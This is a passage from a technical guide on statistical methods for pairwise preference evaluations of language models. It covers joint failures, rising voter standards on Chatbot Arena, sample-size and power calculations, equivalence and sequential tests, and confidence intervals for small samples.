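Assessor 1 was the strictest of the three, and their range for SFT+DPO lies entirely above the other two assessors' ranges. The combined range of 18.8% to 31.5% therefore averages over different standards. None of these ranges includes the sampling error from choosing 150 prompts and three assessors.

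A model that appears in two comparisons has two ranges for its failure rate, and the rate should lie in both if the assessors keep to one standard. SFT-Only's range is 14.4% to 28.8% from its comparison with the Baseline and 14.7% to 42.7% from its comparison with SFT+DPO, so its failure rate should be between 14.7% and 28.8%. The same step doesn't narrow SFT+DPO's range. The two models' ranges overlap so much that we can conclude little about which model failed more often. Combining ranges this way also needs caution in this study, because assessors 2 and 3 seem to have changed how they used "both fail" from one comparison to the next.

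### Leaving joint failures out of the count

Some evaluators drop joint failures and calculate the win share from the remaining comparisons. This divides the win share by 1 − J, where J is the share of joint failures, so the win share can only go up. For example, SFT+DPO's win share against the Baseline rises from 46% to 56%.

Excluding joint failures raises the win share most where the models do worst. A tuned model with 30 wins, 10 losses, 10 ties and 50 joint failures on 100 prompts has a win share of 30%, or 60% without the joint failures. A second model with 60 wins, 20 losses, 20 ties and no joint failures also has a win share of 60%, even though the first gave unacceptable answers to at least half of the prompts.

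Dropping joint failures has the advantage of reducing the effect of a strict assessor. SFT+DPO's win share was 35% with assessor 1 and 53% with assessor 3. Without joint failures, it was 51% and 59%, so more than half of the gap came from differences in how often the two assessors rejected both answers. Someone who wants to know only which model is better can reasonably use the decisive win rate, which leaves out joint failures, but the joint-failure rate should still appear beside it.

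Another common practice is to count a joint failure as half a win for each model, like a tie. Chen and colleagues do this when they calculate the strength of each Arena model. The practice makes two models that often fail together look more evenly matched. For SFT+DPO against the Baseline, the tie-adjusted win rate is 67%, compared with 70% when joint failures are dropped.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

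Joint-failure rates from different months may not be comparable, even if the models and the kind of judge stay the same. Users often complain that a chatbot has become worse, and Chen and colleagues investigated whether the users had instead become harder to please.

The team used votes from Chatbot Arena, including those for "both are bad". Many models on the site were fixed versions, either dated releases that the vendor presents as unchanging or models with published weights. The team took all 1,260,967 votes on comparisons between two fixed models from May 2023 to August 2024, covering 2,231 pairs. They then estimated how the votes on each pair changed over time, so that new models could not affect the result by changing which models people were judging.

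| Change per month for the same pair of models | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", so an increase of 1.71 points a month is large. The trend is also visible without a statistical model. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

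Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by between −1.9 and +1.9 points (95% interval). The stronger model's share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and levelled off only around December. The evidence for stable preferences therefore comes from 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast.

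The share of "both are bad" votes can stay nearly the same even when models improve substantially. Across the whole site, with new models included, it was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, yet a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023.

#### Was it the voters?

Harder prompts, changes in how companies ran the models, or changes to the website could also have produced the trend. The researchers repeated the analysis in many ways, including these:

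| Check | "Both are bad", points per month |
|---|---|
| Adjusting for prompt language, code, mathematics and difficulty | +1.63 |
| Only easy English prompts with a single question | +1.30 |
| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic releases | +1.41 |
| Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | +1.16 |
| Only changes between one update of the voting page and the next | +1.03 |
| The same voter over time | +1.90 |
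| The same voter on the same pair of models | +2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

The trend was positive in all 28 robustness checks and statistically significant in 27. The exception was a small set of frequently repeated prompts, where the estimate was similar (+1.61) but very uncertain.

Individual voters became harsher over time, so a changing audience cannot be the whole explanation. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison did not make a voter's next verdict harsher, so the change seems to build up slowly. Chen and colleagues conclude that people judge a model against the general standard of AI they have come to know, which rises as AI improves.

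The main weakness is that the data contain no prompts or answers, so the adjustment for difficulty relies on seven yes-or-no tags. People may have learned to ask harder questions in ways the tags do not capture. This could affect the same voter over time and would affect all models together, just as a rising standard would. However, adjusting for the available information about prompts and conversations lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. Even if unmeasured features of the prompts mattered as much as the measured ones, prompts would have to explain about twelve times as much of the variation in votes as the measured features do to remove the trend. Harder prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend, though they may explain part of it.

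The study also cannot distinguish voters raising their threshold from voters reading more closely, and it has no record of which other AI systems they used. It identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. The data end in August 2024, so they do not show whether standards have kept rising at the same pace.

#### Correcting for the change

The trend was similar across models, so the researchers could use votes on some pairs to correct votes on others. For each of the 18 fixed models with the most usable data, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on pairs that did.

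Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. Afterwards the average was 0.19 points. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend, so the correction works well on average but can be wrong for a particular model.

Comparing evaluations from different dates can mislead a developer. If the joint-failure rate rises by 1.71 points a month, it would rise by about 10 points in six months even if neither model changed. The win share would also fall, because joint failures replace decisive votes. In 2024, the fall in decisive votes was enough to lower the stronger model's win share by nearly 10 points, while its decisive win rate stayed the same. The problem is much smaller within one evaluation, because the judge sees both answers at the same time. The standards of paid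 experts with written criteria may also drift less than those of Arena's volunteers.

### Ways to measure absolute quality

#### Asking whether each answer is acceptable

The most direct remedy is to ask both which answer in each pair is better and whether each answer is acceptable, as Chen and colleagues recommend for evaluation sites. The acceptability ratings give each model's failure rate without the assumptions above. They also show how many prompts got an acceptable answer only after tuning and how many only before it. If those counts are 15 and 5 out of 100 prompts, the failure rate fell by 10 percentage points.

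When Sencar and colleagues built their training data, experts rated answers from three models separately as "great", "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The team had considered showing more models but found that reading so many long answers was too much work. In their final evaluation, rating only some of the answers would have been enough to replace the ranges with single figures. A tie or a joint failure already shows whether both answers are acceptable, so assessors would have needed to rate only the losing answer in each decisive comparison, or 262 of the 448 judgments for SFT+DPO against the Baseline. Rating the winners as well would have tested the assumption that they were all acceptable.

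Acceptability ratings have the same weakness as the "both fail" label, since they depend on each judge's standard and can drift. But they make differences in standards visible, for example when two judges prefer the same answer and disagree about whether it is good enough.

#### Scoring answers as well as comparing them

Numerical scores are more detailed than yes-or-no ratings and can reveal rare, severe failures that a win rate hides. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, tested this by adding long random strings to 5% of the outputs of six text-generation systems. For the best system, this raised the average number of edits needed to match the reference text from 162 to 273, almost as many as the third-best undamaged system needed. In a ranking based on pairwise comparisons, the damaged version still came second, behind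 only the undamaged original.

A system that fails badly on 5% of prompts can lose at most 5% of its comparisons because of those failures. The experiment used one small dataset and determined the winners with a formula that compared each output with a reference text, but the same limit applies to any judge.

Scores from a language-model judge may be too noisy for this purpose. Yi and colleagues chose comparisons because they expected scores to be unstable. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, measured the problem on 1,086 pieces of creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5. They had the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B score each piece five times. Its scores had almost no relation to the experts' ratings, rising by an average of only 0.028 points for each one-point rise in the expert rating.

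Zhao and colleagues estimate that ranking answers by these scores is 4.5 times as noisy as comparing them directly, which makes direct comparison look better than it was. For two pieces one expert point apart, the noise estimates imply that the scores would order them correctly about 51% of the time, compared with 55% for direct comparison. Even with larger gaps, direct comparison was right only 56% to 64% of the time. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the slope used to calculate it. That slope is 0.028, and a slope twice as large would still be close to zero but would halve the ratio.

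The result concerns one fairly small judge on a subjective task, so it is not a general argument against scores. It does show that a developer should check scores against expert ratings before relying on them. Averaging over more answers reduces random error, but it would not have fixed these scores, because a one-point improvement in quality would have moved the average by about 0.03 points.

#### Judging the same reference pairs again

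To compare failure rates over time, an evaluator can keep a set of old prompts with two stored answers each and mix them into every new evaluation. These prompts and answers stay the same, so a change in their joint-failure rate must come from the judges or from chance. The evaluator subtracts that change from the new results. Chen and colleagues gave fixed models new prompts each time, and they note that fixed prompts and answers would be a stricter reference.

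This requires extra judgments, and the correction adds noise. With 100 reference pairs and a joint-failure rate of 17%, the estimated change between two evaluations has a standard error of about 5 points if the two sets of verdicts are independent. That is as large as three months of drift at the rate seen on Arena. The error is smaller if the same judges return and are mostly consistent, but those judges may remember the answers. For evaluations a few weeks apart, a small reference set would probably add more error than it removes. Over a year, when the drift could reach 20 points, even 100 pairs would be useful.

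A reference set keeps the standard constant but doesn't show whether that standard is the right one. If users now expect more from a chatbot, an answer that was good enough two years ago may not be good enough today. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest publishing both the corrected figure, which shows whether the model has changed, and the uncorrected one, which shows whether people are satisfied with it now.

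## How many comparisons are needed to detect an improvement?

When two versions are equally good, one of them will win at least 60 of 100 decisive comparisons by chance about 6% of the time. To show that tuning helped, an evaluator needs enough comparisons to distinguish a real improvement from chance. The number needed depends mainly on the size of the improvement.

### Significance level and power

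The significance level is the probability that a test reports a difference between two equally good versions. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size. Evaluators usually set the significance level at 5% and aim for 80% or 90% power. The tests below are two-sided unless stated otherwise.

Suppose there are n decisive comparisons. If the versions are equally good, the observed decisive win rate varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A 5% test reports a difference when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. For 90% power, the true rate has to lie another 1.28 standard deviations beyond that threshold, because a normally distributed result falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean only 10% of the time. The smallest preference margin δ that the test detects with 90% power is therefore

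δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

and solving for n gives

n = 3.24² / 4δ² ≈ 2.63 / δ²

For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28 and the constant falls from 2.63 to 1.96.

| True decisive win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 |

Halving the win rate's margin over 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether language models favour their own answers to medical questions, reports that detecting a 65% win rate with 90% power requires about 114 observations.

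Many evaluators have a fixed number of comparisons and want to know what they can detect:

| Decisive comparisons | Observed rate needed for significance | True rate detected with 90% power | Chance of detecting a true 60% | Chance of detecting a true 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 73% | 29% | 11% |
| 100 | 60% | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| 200 | 57% | 61% | 81% | 29% |

Small evaluations also exaggerate improvements that reach significance. With 100 decisive comparisons, the tuned model has to win about 60% for the result to be significant. If its true win rate is 55%, every significant result in its favour will show at least twice its true margin over 50%.

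### Ties and joint failures

Ties and joint failures do not count towards n, so the number of prompts needed is n divided by the share of comparisons that are decisive. If 70% are decisive, detecting a 60% win rate among them takes 263/0.7, or about 376 prompts.

Another way is to work with the net win rate, scoring each comparison +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a sample-size formula for any score that compares two models on the same prompts. It needs only the variance of the differences, which for these scores is W + L − (W − L)², where W and L are the shares of wins and losses. For 90% power,

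number of prompts = 10.5 × [W + L − (W − L)²] / (W − L)²

Sencar and colleagues reported that SFT+DPO won 28.0% of comparisons against SFT-Only and lost 20.9%. If each prompt supplies one verdict, both calculation methods give roughly 1,000 prompts for 90% power to detect a difference of this size. The study's 150 prompts would give a 24% chance of detecting it, or about 35% with the study's one-sided test. Having three assessors judge each prompt raises that chance, but by less than using three times as many prompts would.

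This calculation treats the observed rates as the true ones, but 150 prompts are too few to estimate those rates precisely. With the same share of decisive comparisons, the evaluation would need about 4,200 prompts if the true lead were 3.5 points instead of 7.1, while 250 would be enough if it were 14 points.

The 2.63 formula overestimates the number of prompts needed when used with a tie-adjusted win rate, because scoring ties as half a win reduces the noise as well as the margin. For example, 45% wins, 25% losses and 30% ties give a tie-adjusted rate of 60%. The formula then gives 263 prompts, but only about 175 to 185 are needed.

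### Preference margins in Arena and MT-Bench

How many comparisons a typical evaluation needs depends on the margins found in practice. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured them for 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes, and for 15 pairs on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of curated prompts. The last two columns give the decisive comparisons needed for 90% power:

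| | Arena margin | MT-Bench margin | Needed, Arena | Needed, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 0.047 | 395 | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 0.187 | 73 | 75 |
| Median | 0.321 | 0.285 | 26 | 32 |

In the median Arena pair, the stronger model wins 82% of decisive votes, so the two models are easy to separate. A tuned model and its earlier version are more likely to resemble the most closely matched pairs. For example, SFT+DPO's margin over SFT-Only was 0.073.

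Six of the 34 Arena pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin, 0.072, requires 506 judgments, while a margin of 0.10 requires only 263. About three of the 34 pairs (9%) therefore needed 500 or more, although Lee writes that all six did. On MT-Bench, three of the 15 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and their median margin requires 1,878 judgments.

Close pairs also tie more often. Their median tie rate was 21.1%, compared with 11.4% across the well-sampled Arena pairs, so a typical close pair needs about 640 votes, including ties. These estimates are based on very few pairs. The 95% interval for Arena's 10th-percentile margin runs from 0.057, which would require about 810 comparisons, to 0.186, which would require about 76.

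Small margins are common outside chat too. Lee found margins of 0.10 or less in 14.2% of comparisons between image generators and in 41% of model pairs on BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code each model writes. Some of these margins are very noisy, since Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes.

### Can a better choice of prompts reduce the number?

If tuning improved answers to only some types of prompt, an evaluator might detect the improvement with fewer judgments by concentrating on those types. Lee analyses a two-stage method in which the evaluator first collects a few judgments on every type of prompt, then collects the rest on the types with the largest margins for either version.

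Lee proves that when margins are similar across prompt types, no method does substantially better in the worst case than giving each type its natural share of the judgments. This is because an evaluator who neglects one type may miss an improvement that occurs only there. Two-stage allocation can help when the models differ mainly in a few types. As a rule of thumb, Lee suggests it when the top 20% of types, say, account for at least 30% of the sum of squared margins.

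Lee then tested the method by replaying existing votes. On Arena, with prompts grouped by categories such as language, it did not improve average power and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, and the largest gain for a single pair was 17.5 percentage points. Even 8.1% is barely above the 5% that a test would achieve by chance, so for most pairs the evaluation would still have been unlikely to detect a difference. Because the final test uses only the selected types of prompt, a win there does not necessarily mean a win across everything users ask.

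Curated prompts seem to make differences between models easier to detect. When Lee drew 50 judgments per pair of models, the median difference was 6.6 standard errors on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Arena. With 100 judgments, the figures were 9.3 and 6.1. Lee attributes this to preferences varying less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench. For pairs of models tested on both, the between-prompt variance was about 1.5 times as large on Arena.

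That explanation is weaker than it looks because nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote per pair, so disagreement between voters counts as variation between prompts. MT-Bench had several judgments per prompt, so Lee could separate the two. Adding both kinds of variance gives 0.102 for Arena and 0.081 for MT-Bench, a ratio of about 1.3. Lee also says that curated prompts produce larger margins, but the percentiles above do not show this. The two benchmarks also compared different sets of model pairs, which may explain some of MT-Bench's advantage.

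The margin measured on curated prompts may not carry over to ordinary use. Lee notes that this also affects planning, because a developer who relies on a margin from a curated benchmark can underestimate how many comparisons an evaluation on open-ended prompts will need.

### Planning from a pilot

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. The evaluator then divides 2.63 by the square of the pilot's margin over 50% to get the number of comparisons needed. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 leads to a plan for 731 comparisons. If the evaluator cannot collect enough comparisons, Lee recommends either switching to curated prompts or reporting that the evaluation is too small.

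A pilot of 50 comparisons is too small to support such an exact plan. The 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 42% to 70%, so the tuned model could be worse than the earlier version, or so much better that 66 comparisons would be enough to detect the improvement.

The errors matter most when the pilot looks good. Suppose the true decisive win rate is 60%, which requires 263 comparisons. In about 24% of pilots with 50 comparisons, the tuned model will win 33 or more, and the formula will then give a sample size of 103 at most. An evaluation of that size has only about a 53% chance of detecting the improvement. If developers run a full evaluation only after an encouraging pilot, many of their evaluations will be too small.

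Planning for the smallest improvement that would matter is safer. A developer who would release the new version only for a decisive win rate of at least 60% needs 263 decisive comparisons, whatever the pilot shows. The pilot can still help estimate the share of ties and joint failures and find problems with the instructions.

### The resolution ratio

Kotawala proposes reporting a resolution ratio after an evaluation. This is the number of prompts used divided by the number needed to detect a difference of the observed size, normally with 80% power. For SFT+DPO against SFT-Only, the formula gives about 750 prompts at 80% power, so an evaluation with 150 prompts has a ratio of 0.2.

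A result can be statistically significant even when the evaluation has low statistical power. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning with 10,042 questions, two models differed by 0.46 percentage points with a p-value of .049. If the real difference were that large, an evaluation of the same size would miss it about half the time.

The ratio provides no evidence beyond the p-value, because each can be calculated from the other. Kotawala therefore warns against using power at the observed effect to argue that a ranking is true or false. The same caution applies to the 24% figure above, which is useful for planning a repeat of the study but provides no new evidence about whether the new preference pairs helped.

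Kotawala applied the ratio to accuracy scores on two public leaderboards. On the first, the ratio was below 1 for 11 of 40 comparisons. These included all seven comparisons with gaps of 2 percentage points or less, but none with gaps above 5. On the second, which had 12,032 questions, the ratio was below 1 for 4 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten. To check the formula, Kotawala drew samples of the recommended size for three pairs of models and found a power of 80% to 83%.

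The variance of the differences also matters when an evaluator scores each version separately, for example by its wins against a shared opponent. In Kotawala's data, a formula that treated the two models' scores as unrelated overestimated the number of prompts needed by a median factor of 2.15. A common correction, multiplying the calculator's answer by one minus the correlation, can give too few. In one example that needed 1,028 prompts, it gave 515 with three of the five tools that Kotawala checked.

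### Showing that two versions are equally good

A non-significant result does not show that two versions are equal. With 50 decisive comparisons, a test will miss a true win rate of 60% about 71% of the time. An evaluator who treated every non-significant result as "no difference" could wrongly conclude that the versions are equal because they collected too little data.

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the two versions differ by at least a margin m, in either direction. The evaluator sets m in advance, at a size below which a difference would not matter. The usual method is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which both reject when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. A non-inferiority test rules out only a loss larger than m, which is often all a developer needs when the new version is cheaper or safer and just has to be about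 as good as the old one.

For two versions that are in fact equal, with 48.9% of comparisons decisive as in the SFT+DPO example, 90% power requires:

| Margin on the net win rate | Prompts for non-inferiority | Prompts for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 420 | 530 |
| 5 points | 1,680 | 2,120 |

If each of the 150 prompts in that comparison had produced one independent verdict, the 90% interval for SFT+DPO's lead would run from about −2 to +16 points. This rules out a loss of 5 points but not a gain of 15. If the team had chosen a 5-point margin beforehand, the data would therefore support a claim that the new pairs did little or no harm. The data would not support a claim that the new pairs made no difference.

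Developers rarely state such a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none gave a numerical margin in advance. In Singh's own experiment, two compressed copies of a model scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems. But on 9.1% of the problems only the first copy was right, and on 8.5% only the second was. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems.

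Even that number is too low, because Singh's formula gives 80% power for a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test has to rule out a difference as large as the margin in both directions, so its power would be only about 60%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,800 problems. It would take more if the copies differ slightly, because the true difference would be closer to the margin.

A difference can be real but too small to matter. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares a small tuned model with GPT-4o mini on a five-point rating scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229, which excludes zero but lies within the margin, so the models count as equivalent.

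The conclusion depends on the margin, so the evaluator should justify the margin before seeing the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points because the gap between its top group of models and the next was 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that its data would have satisfied. The data rule out effects larger than that margin, but, as the paper acknowledges, this does not establish equivalence, because any data would satisfy a wide enough margin.

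### Stopping as soon as the result looks good

Judgments usually arrive over days or weeks. Checking the p-value along the way and stopping once it falls below .05 produces more false positives, because each check is another opportunity for a significant result to occur by chance. When two versions are equally good, checking after each of five equal batches raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. With ten checks it is 19%, and with twenty it is 25%. With unlimited checks, an evaluator would eventually find a significant difference between two identical models.

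Sequential tests allow early stopping by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, recommend Pocock's method from clinical trials, which applies one stricter threshold at every planned check. With five checks, the threshold is 2.41 standard deviations instead of 1.96. If the evaluator checks after every 64 decisive comparisons, the tuned model has to win 42 of the first 64, instead of 40, to end the evaluation. This raises the maximum sample by about 21%, from 263 comparisons to roughly 320 for a true win rate of 60%, though many evaluations will stop well before that.

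Arviv and colleagues also suggest stopping when the difference is clearly within an equivalence margin, or when a worthwhile improvement has become unlikely. They report an 80% cost saving when estimating one model's score to within 2.5 points, not when comparing two models. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), savings are smallest for models of similar quality, and comparing them may require almost the whole benchmark.

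#### Tests that remain valid at any stopping time

Pocock's method requires the evaluator to fix the number of checks in advance, but other tests allow a check after every judgment. In one kind, the evaluator starts with an imaginary £1 and repeatedly bets part of the balance, at even odds, that the tuned model will win the next decisive comparison. If the versions are equally good, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the £1 ever grows to £20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who declares an improvement when the balance reaches £20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, however often they check. For a two-sided test, the evaluator runs a second account that bets on the earlier version, and declares a difference when either account reaches £40.

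Suppose the true decisive win rate is 60% and the evaluator bets 20% of the account on each comparison, so the account grows by a fifth after a win and shrinks by a fifth after a loss. It reaches £40 after about 190 comparisons on average, while a test with a fixed sample size and 90% power needs 263. But one evaluation in ten will take more than about 360, so betting does not always require fewer comparisons.

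A bet of 20% is best only when the true win rate is 60%, and the evaluator does not know the true rate. Tests that have to work for a range of differences need more comparisons. On the leaderboard with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that continuous monitoring required about 2.15 times as many questions as a single test at the end.

Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, convert a fixed-size test into one that can stop at any time. After each result, the evaluator calculates the probability that the full test would be significant if the remaining results came from two equally good versions. The evaluation stops when this probability passes a high threshold, so a strong early lead can end it before all the planned comparisons are made.

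#### Choosing which prompts to judge next

Two papers from November 2026 combine betting tests with a choice of prompts. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict which prompts will produce a clear winner, and asks people to judge those more often. It weights each judgment to correct for the uneven sampling, so the test still concerns the win rate over all prompts, which is not true of Lee's two-stage method. Poor predictions can slow the test down but do not increase its error rate.

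The method ranked between 17 and 46 models using about 7% to 22% of the available judgments. Much of that saving comes from sorting the models without comparing every pair, which doesn't help a developer with only two versions. Comparing a single pair took fewer judgments with the chosen prompts than with random ones in 57% to 59% of trials, a modest benefit.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether an update improved a model's accuracy, worsened it, or changed it by less than a stated tolerance. A prompt scores +1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. A language-model judge predicts the score on every prompt, and people label selected prompts one at a time to correct the judge's errors. Four betting tests use these same labels, and the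 probability of a wrong decision stays below the chosen level no matter when labelling stops.

Zhou and colleagues show that labelling the prompts on which the judge is least certain can be very inefficient. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answered a prompt correctly. A design that minimises the variance will rarely select that prompt, so when it does, the label must be weighted heavily to represent the many similar unlabelled prompts. If the judge were wrong, that one label could wipe out the account, so the test can only place small bets. Their method therefore labels each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how wrong the judge's prediction could be.

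Zhou and colleagues tested the method in simulations, on updates of question-answering systems, and on language models taking MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The method needed fewer labels in total than every other method they tried, and its advantage was largest on MMLU-Pro. The variance-minimising design needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, although a better judge should reduce the number needed. The experiments measured correct answers, not preferences. The same scores of +1, 0 and −1 could represent wins, ties and losses, but the savings would then depend on how well a language model predicts people's preferences.

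## Which intervals and tests hold up on a small sample?

Many preference evaluations end with fewer than 100 decisive comparisons, and the usual confidence interval is least reliable at that size. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations, and the percentage in which it actually does is called its coverage. A 95% interval with only 85% coverage is too narrow, so it makes a result look more certain than it is.

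The usual formula takes the observed win rate p among n comparisons and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

This normal approximation estimates the standard error from the observed rate, which is very inaccurate near 0% and 100%. If the tuned model wins nine comparisons out of ten, the interval runs from 71% to 109%. If it wins all ten, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the true win rate is certain to be 100%.

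### The Wilson interval and the sign test

The Wilson interval, published in 1927, avoids both problems. It considers every possible true win rate, calculates the standard error from that rate, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. After ten wins in ten, a true rate of 75% stays in the interval, because its standard error is 13.7 points and the observed 100% is only 1.8 standard errors away. A true rate of 70% is just excluded. Solving for the two ends gives, with z = 1.96,

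[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For ten wins in ten, the interval runs from 72% to 100%. When all n comparisons are wins, the lower end is n / (n + 3.84).

The exact sign test treats each decisive comparison as the toss of a fair coin. Its two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting at least as many heads as the leading version has wins. For ten wins in ten, it is 2/1,024, or about .002. Sencar and colleagues used a one-sided version of the test.

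The exact binomial test needs no approximation, but it is conservative on small samples because the number of wins can only be a whole number. With five decisive comparisons, even five wins give a p-value of .06. With ten, the leading version needs nine wins for a p-value below .05, and the real false-positive rate is 2.1% instead of 5%. A variant called the mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed result. For 14 wins and 6 losses, it lowers the p-value from .115 to .078.

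The Wilson formula works for yes-or-no outcomes, so it suits the decisive win rate and the win share. It does not suit the net or tie-adjusted win rate, because a tie is a third outcome. For those, an evaluator can use an interval that Bonett and Price published in 2012, which adds one win and one loss to the N comparisons before applying the normal formula. With W = (wins + 1)/(N + 2) and L = (losses + 1)/(N + 2), the interval for the net win rate is

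W − L ± 1.96 √([W + L − (W − L)²] / (N + 2))

| Summary number | Interval | Test for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive win rate | Wilson, with n = wins + losses | Sign test |
| Win share | Wilson, with n = all comparisons | None, because its break-even point depends on the ties |
| Net win rate | Bonett–Price | Sign test |
| Tie-adjusted win rate | 50% plus half of each end of the Bonett–Price interval | Sign test |

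### Coverage in simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations of between 3 and 100 questions, with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and its coverage was lower on smaller samples. They call such results "a fairly catastrophic failure", which is strong language for the shortfall at 100 questions, since an interval about 10% wider would fix it. The Wilson interval kept its stated coverage throughout, and so did a simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating every true rate as equally likely. For ten wins in ten, the Bayesian interval runs from 72% to 99.8%.

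Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a larger set of simulations to choose the default methods for the software package evalstats. Some simulations covered a single success rate, and others compared two models on the same questions, with each answer being right or wrong. The results of the two-model comparisons carry over to the net win rate, because questions that only one model gets right correspond to wins and losses, and the rest to ties.

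| Coverage of 95% intervals | 15 items | 50 items | 100 items | Lowest in any scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rate: Wilson | 95.6% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Single rate: normal | 69.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Single rate: bootstrap | 69.4% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Difference: Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| Difference: Bayesian paired | 98.6% | 97.3% | 95.7% | 89.0% |
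| Difference: bootstrap | 62.9% | 82.8% | 88.6% | 1.0% |

Many evaluators use the bootstrap because it seems to assume little. It draws thousands of new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of their averages. These resamples can only contain outcomes that have already occurred. If the tuned model wins all ten of its first ten comparisons, it also wins every comparison in every resample, and the interval has zero width. When losses are rare, a small sample will often contain too few of them, and the resamples repeat the error.

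The simulations overstate the risk for two closely matched versions because they included many extreme true success rates, such as 2% and 98%. With 20 decisive comparisons, the normal interval covers a true win rate of 50% about 96% of the time, but it covers a true win rate of 90% only 88% of the time. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the bootstrap interval for a difference had 83% coverage with 15 items and about 95% with 100. The Wilson and Bonett–Price intervals are still better choices because they are just as easy to calculate.

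#### The disagreement about Bayesian paired intervals

For two models tested on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that allows for correlation between the models' results. Arawjo instead recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which did better in the worst scenario and runs much faster. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions.

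With fewer than 100 questions, the two intervals perform nearly the same. Both averaged above 95% coverage at every size. Their lowest coverage figures, 91.7% and 89.0%, each come from only 300 simulated evaluations, so chance could explain the gap between them. The Bayesian interval also detected real differences slightly more often (24% versus 20%).

The two papers reached different conclusions partly because they tested different things. Bowyer and colleagues did not test Bonett–Price. Their main simulations also drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes, which guarantees that interval good average coverage. When they fixed the accuracies instead, the Bayesian and normal paired intervals performed similarly for equally good models, and the Bayesian interval performed better when the models differed widely in accuracy.

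The intervals probably get worse on larger samples because of how they are computed. The method uses 10,000 random guesses at the true accuracies, each weighted by how well it fits the data. With more data, fewer guesses fit well, so the interval depends on only a few of them. Using more guesses should fix this.

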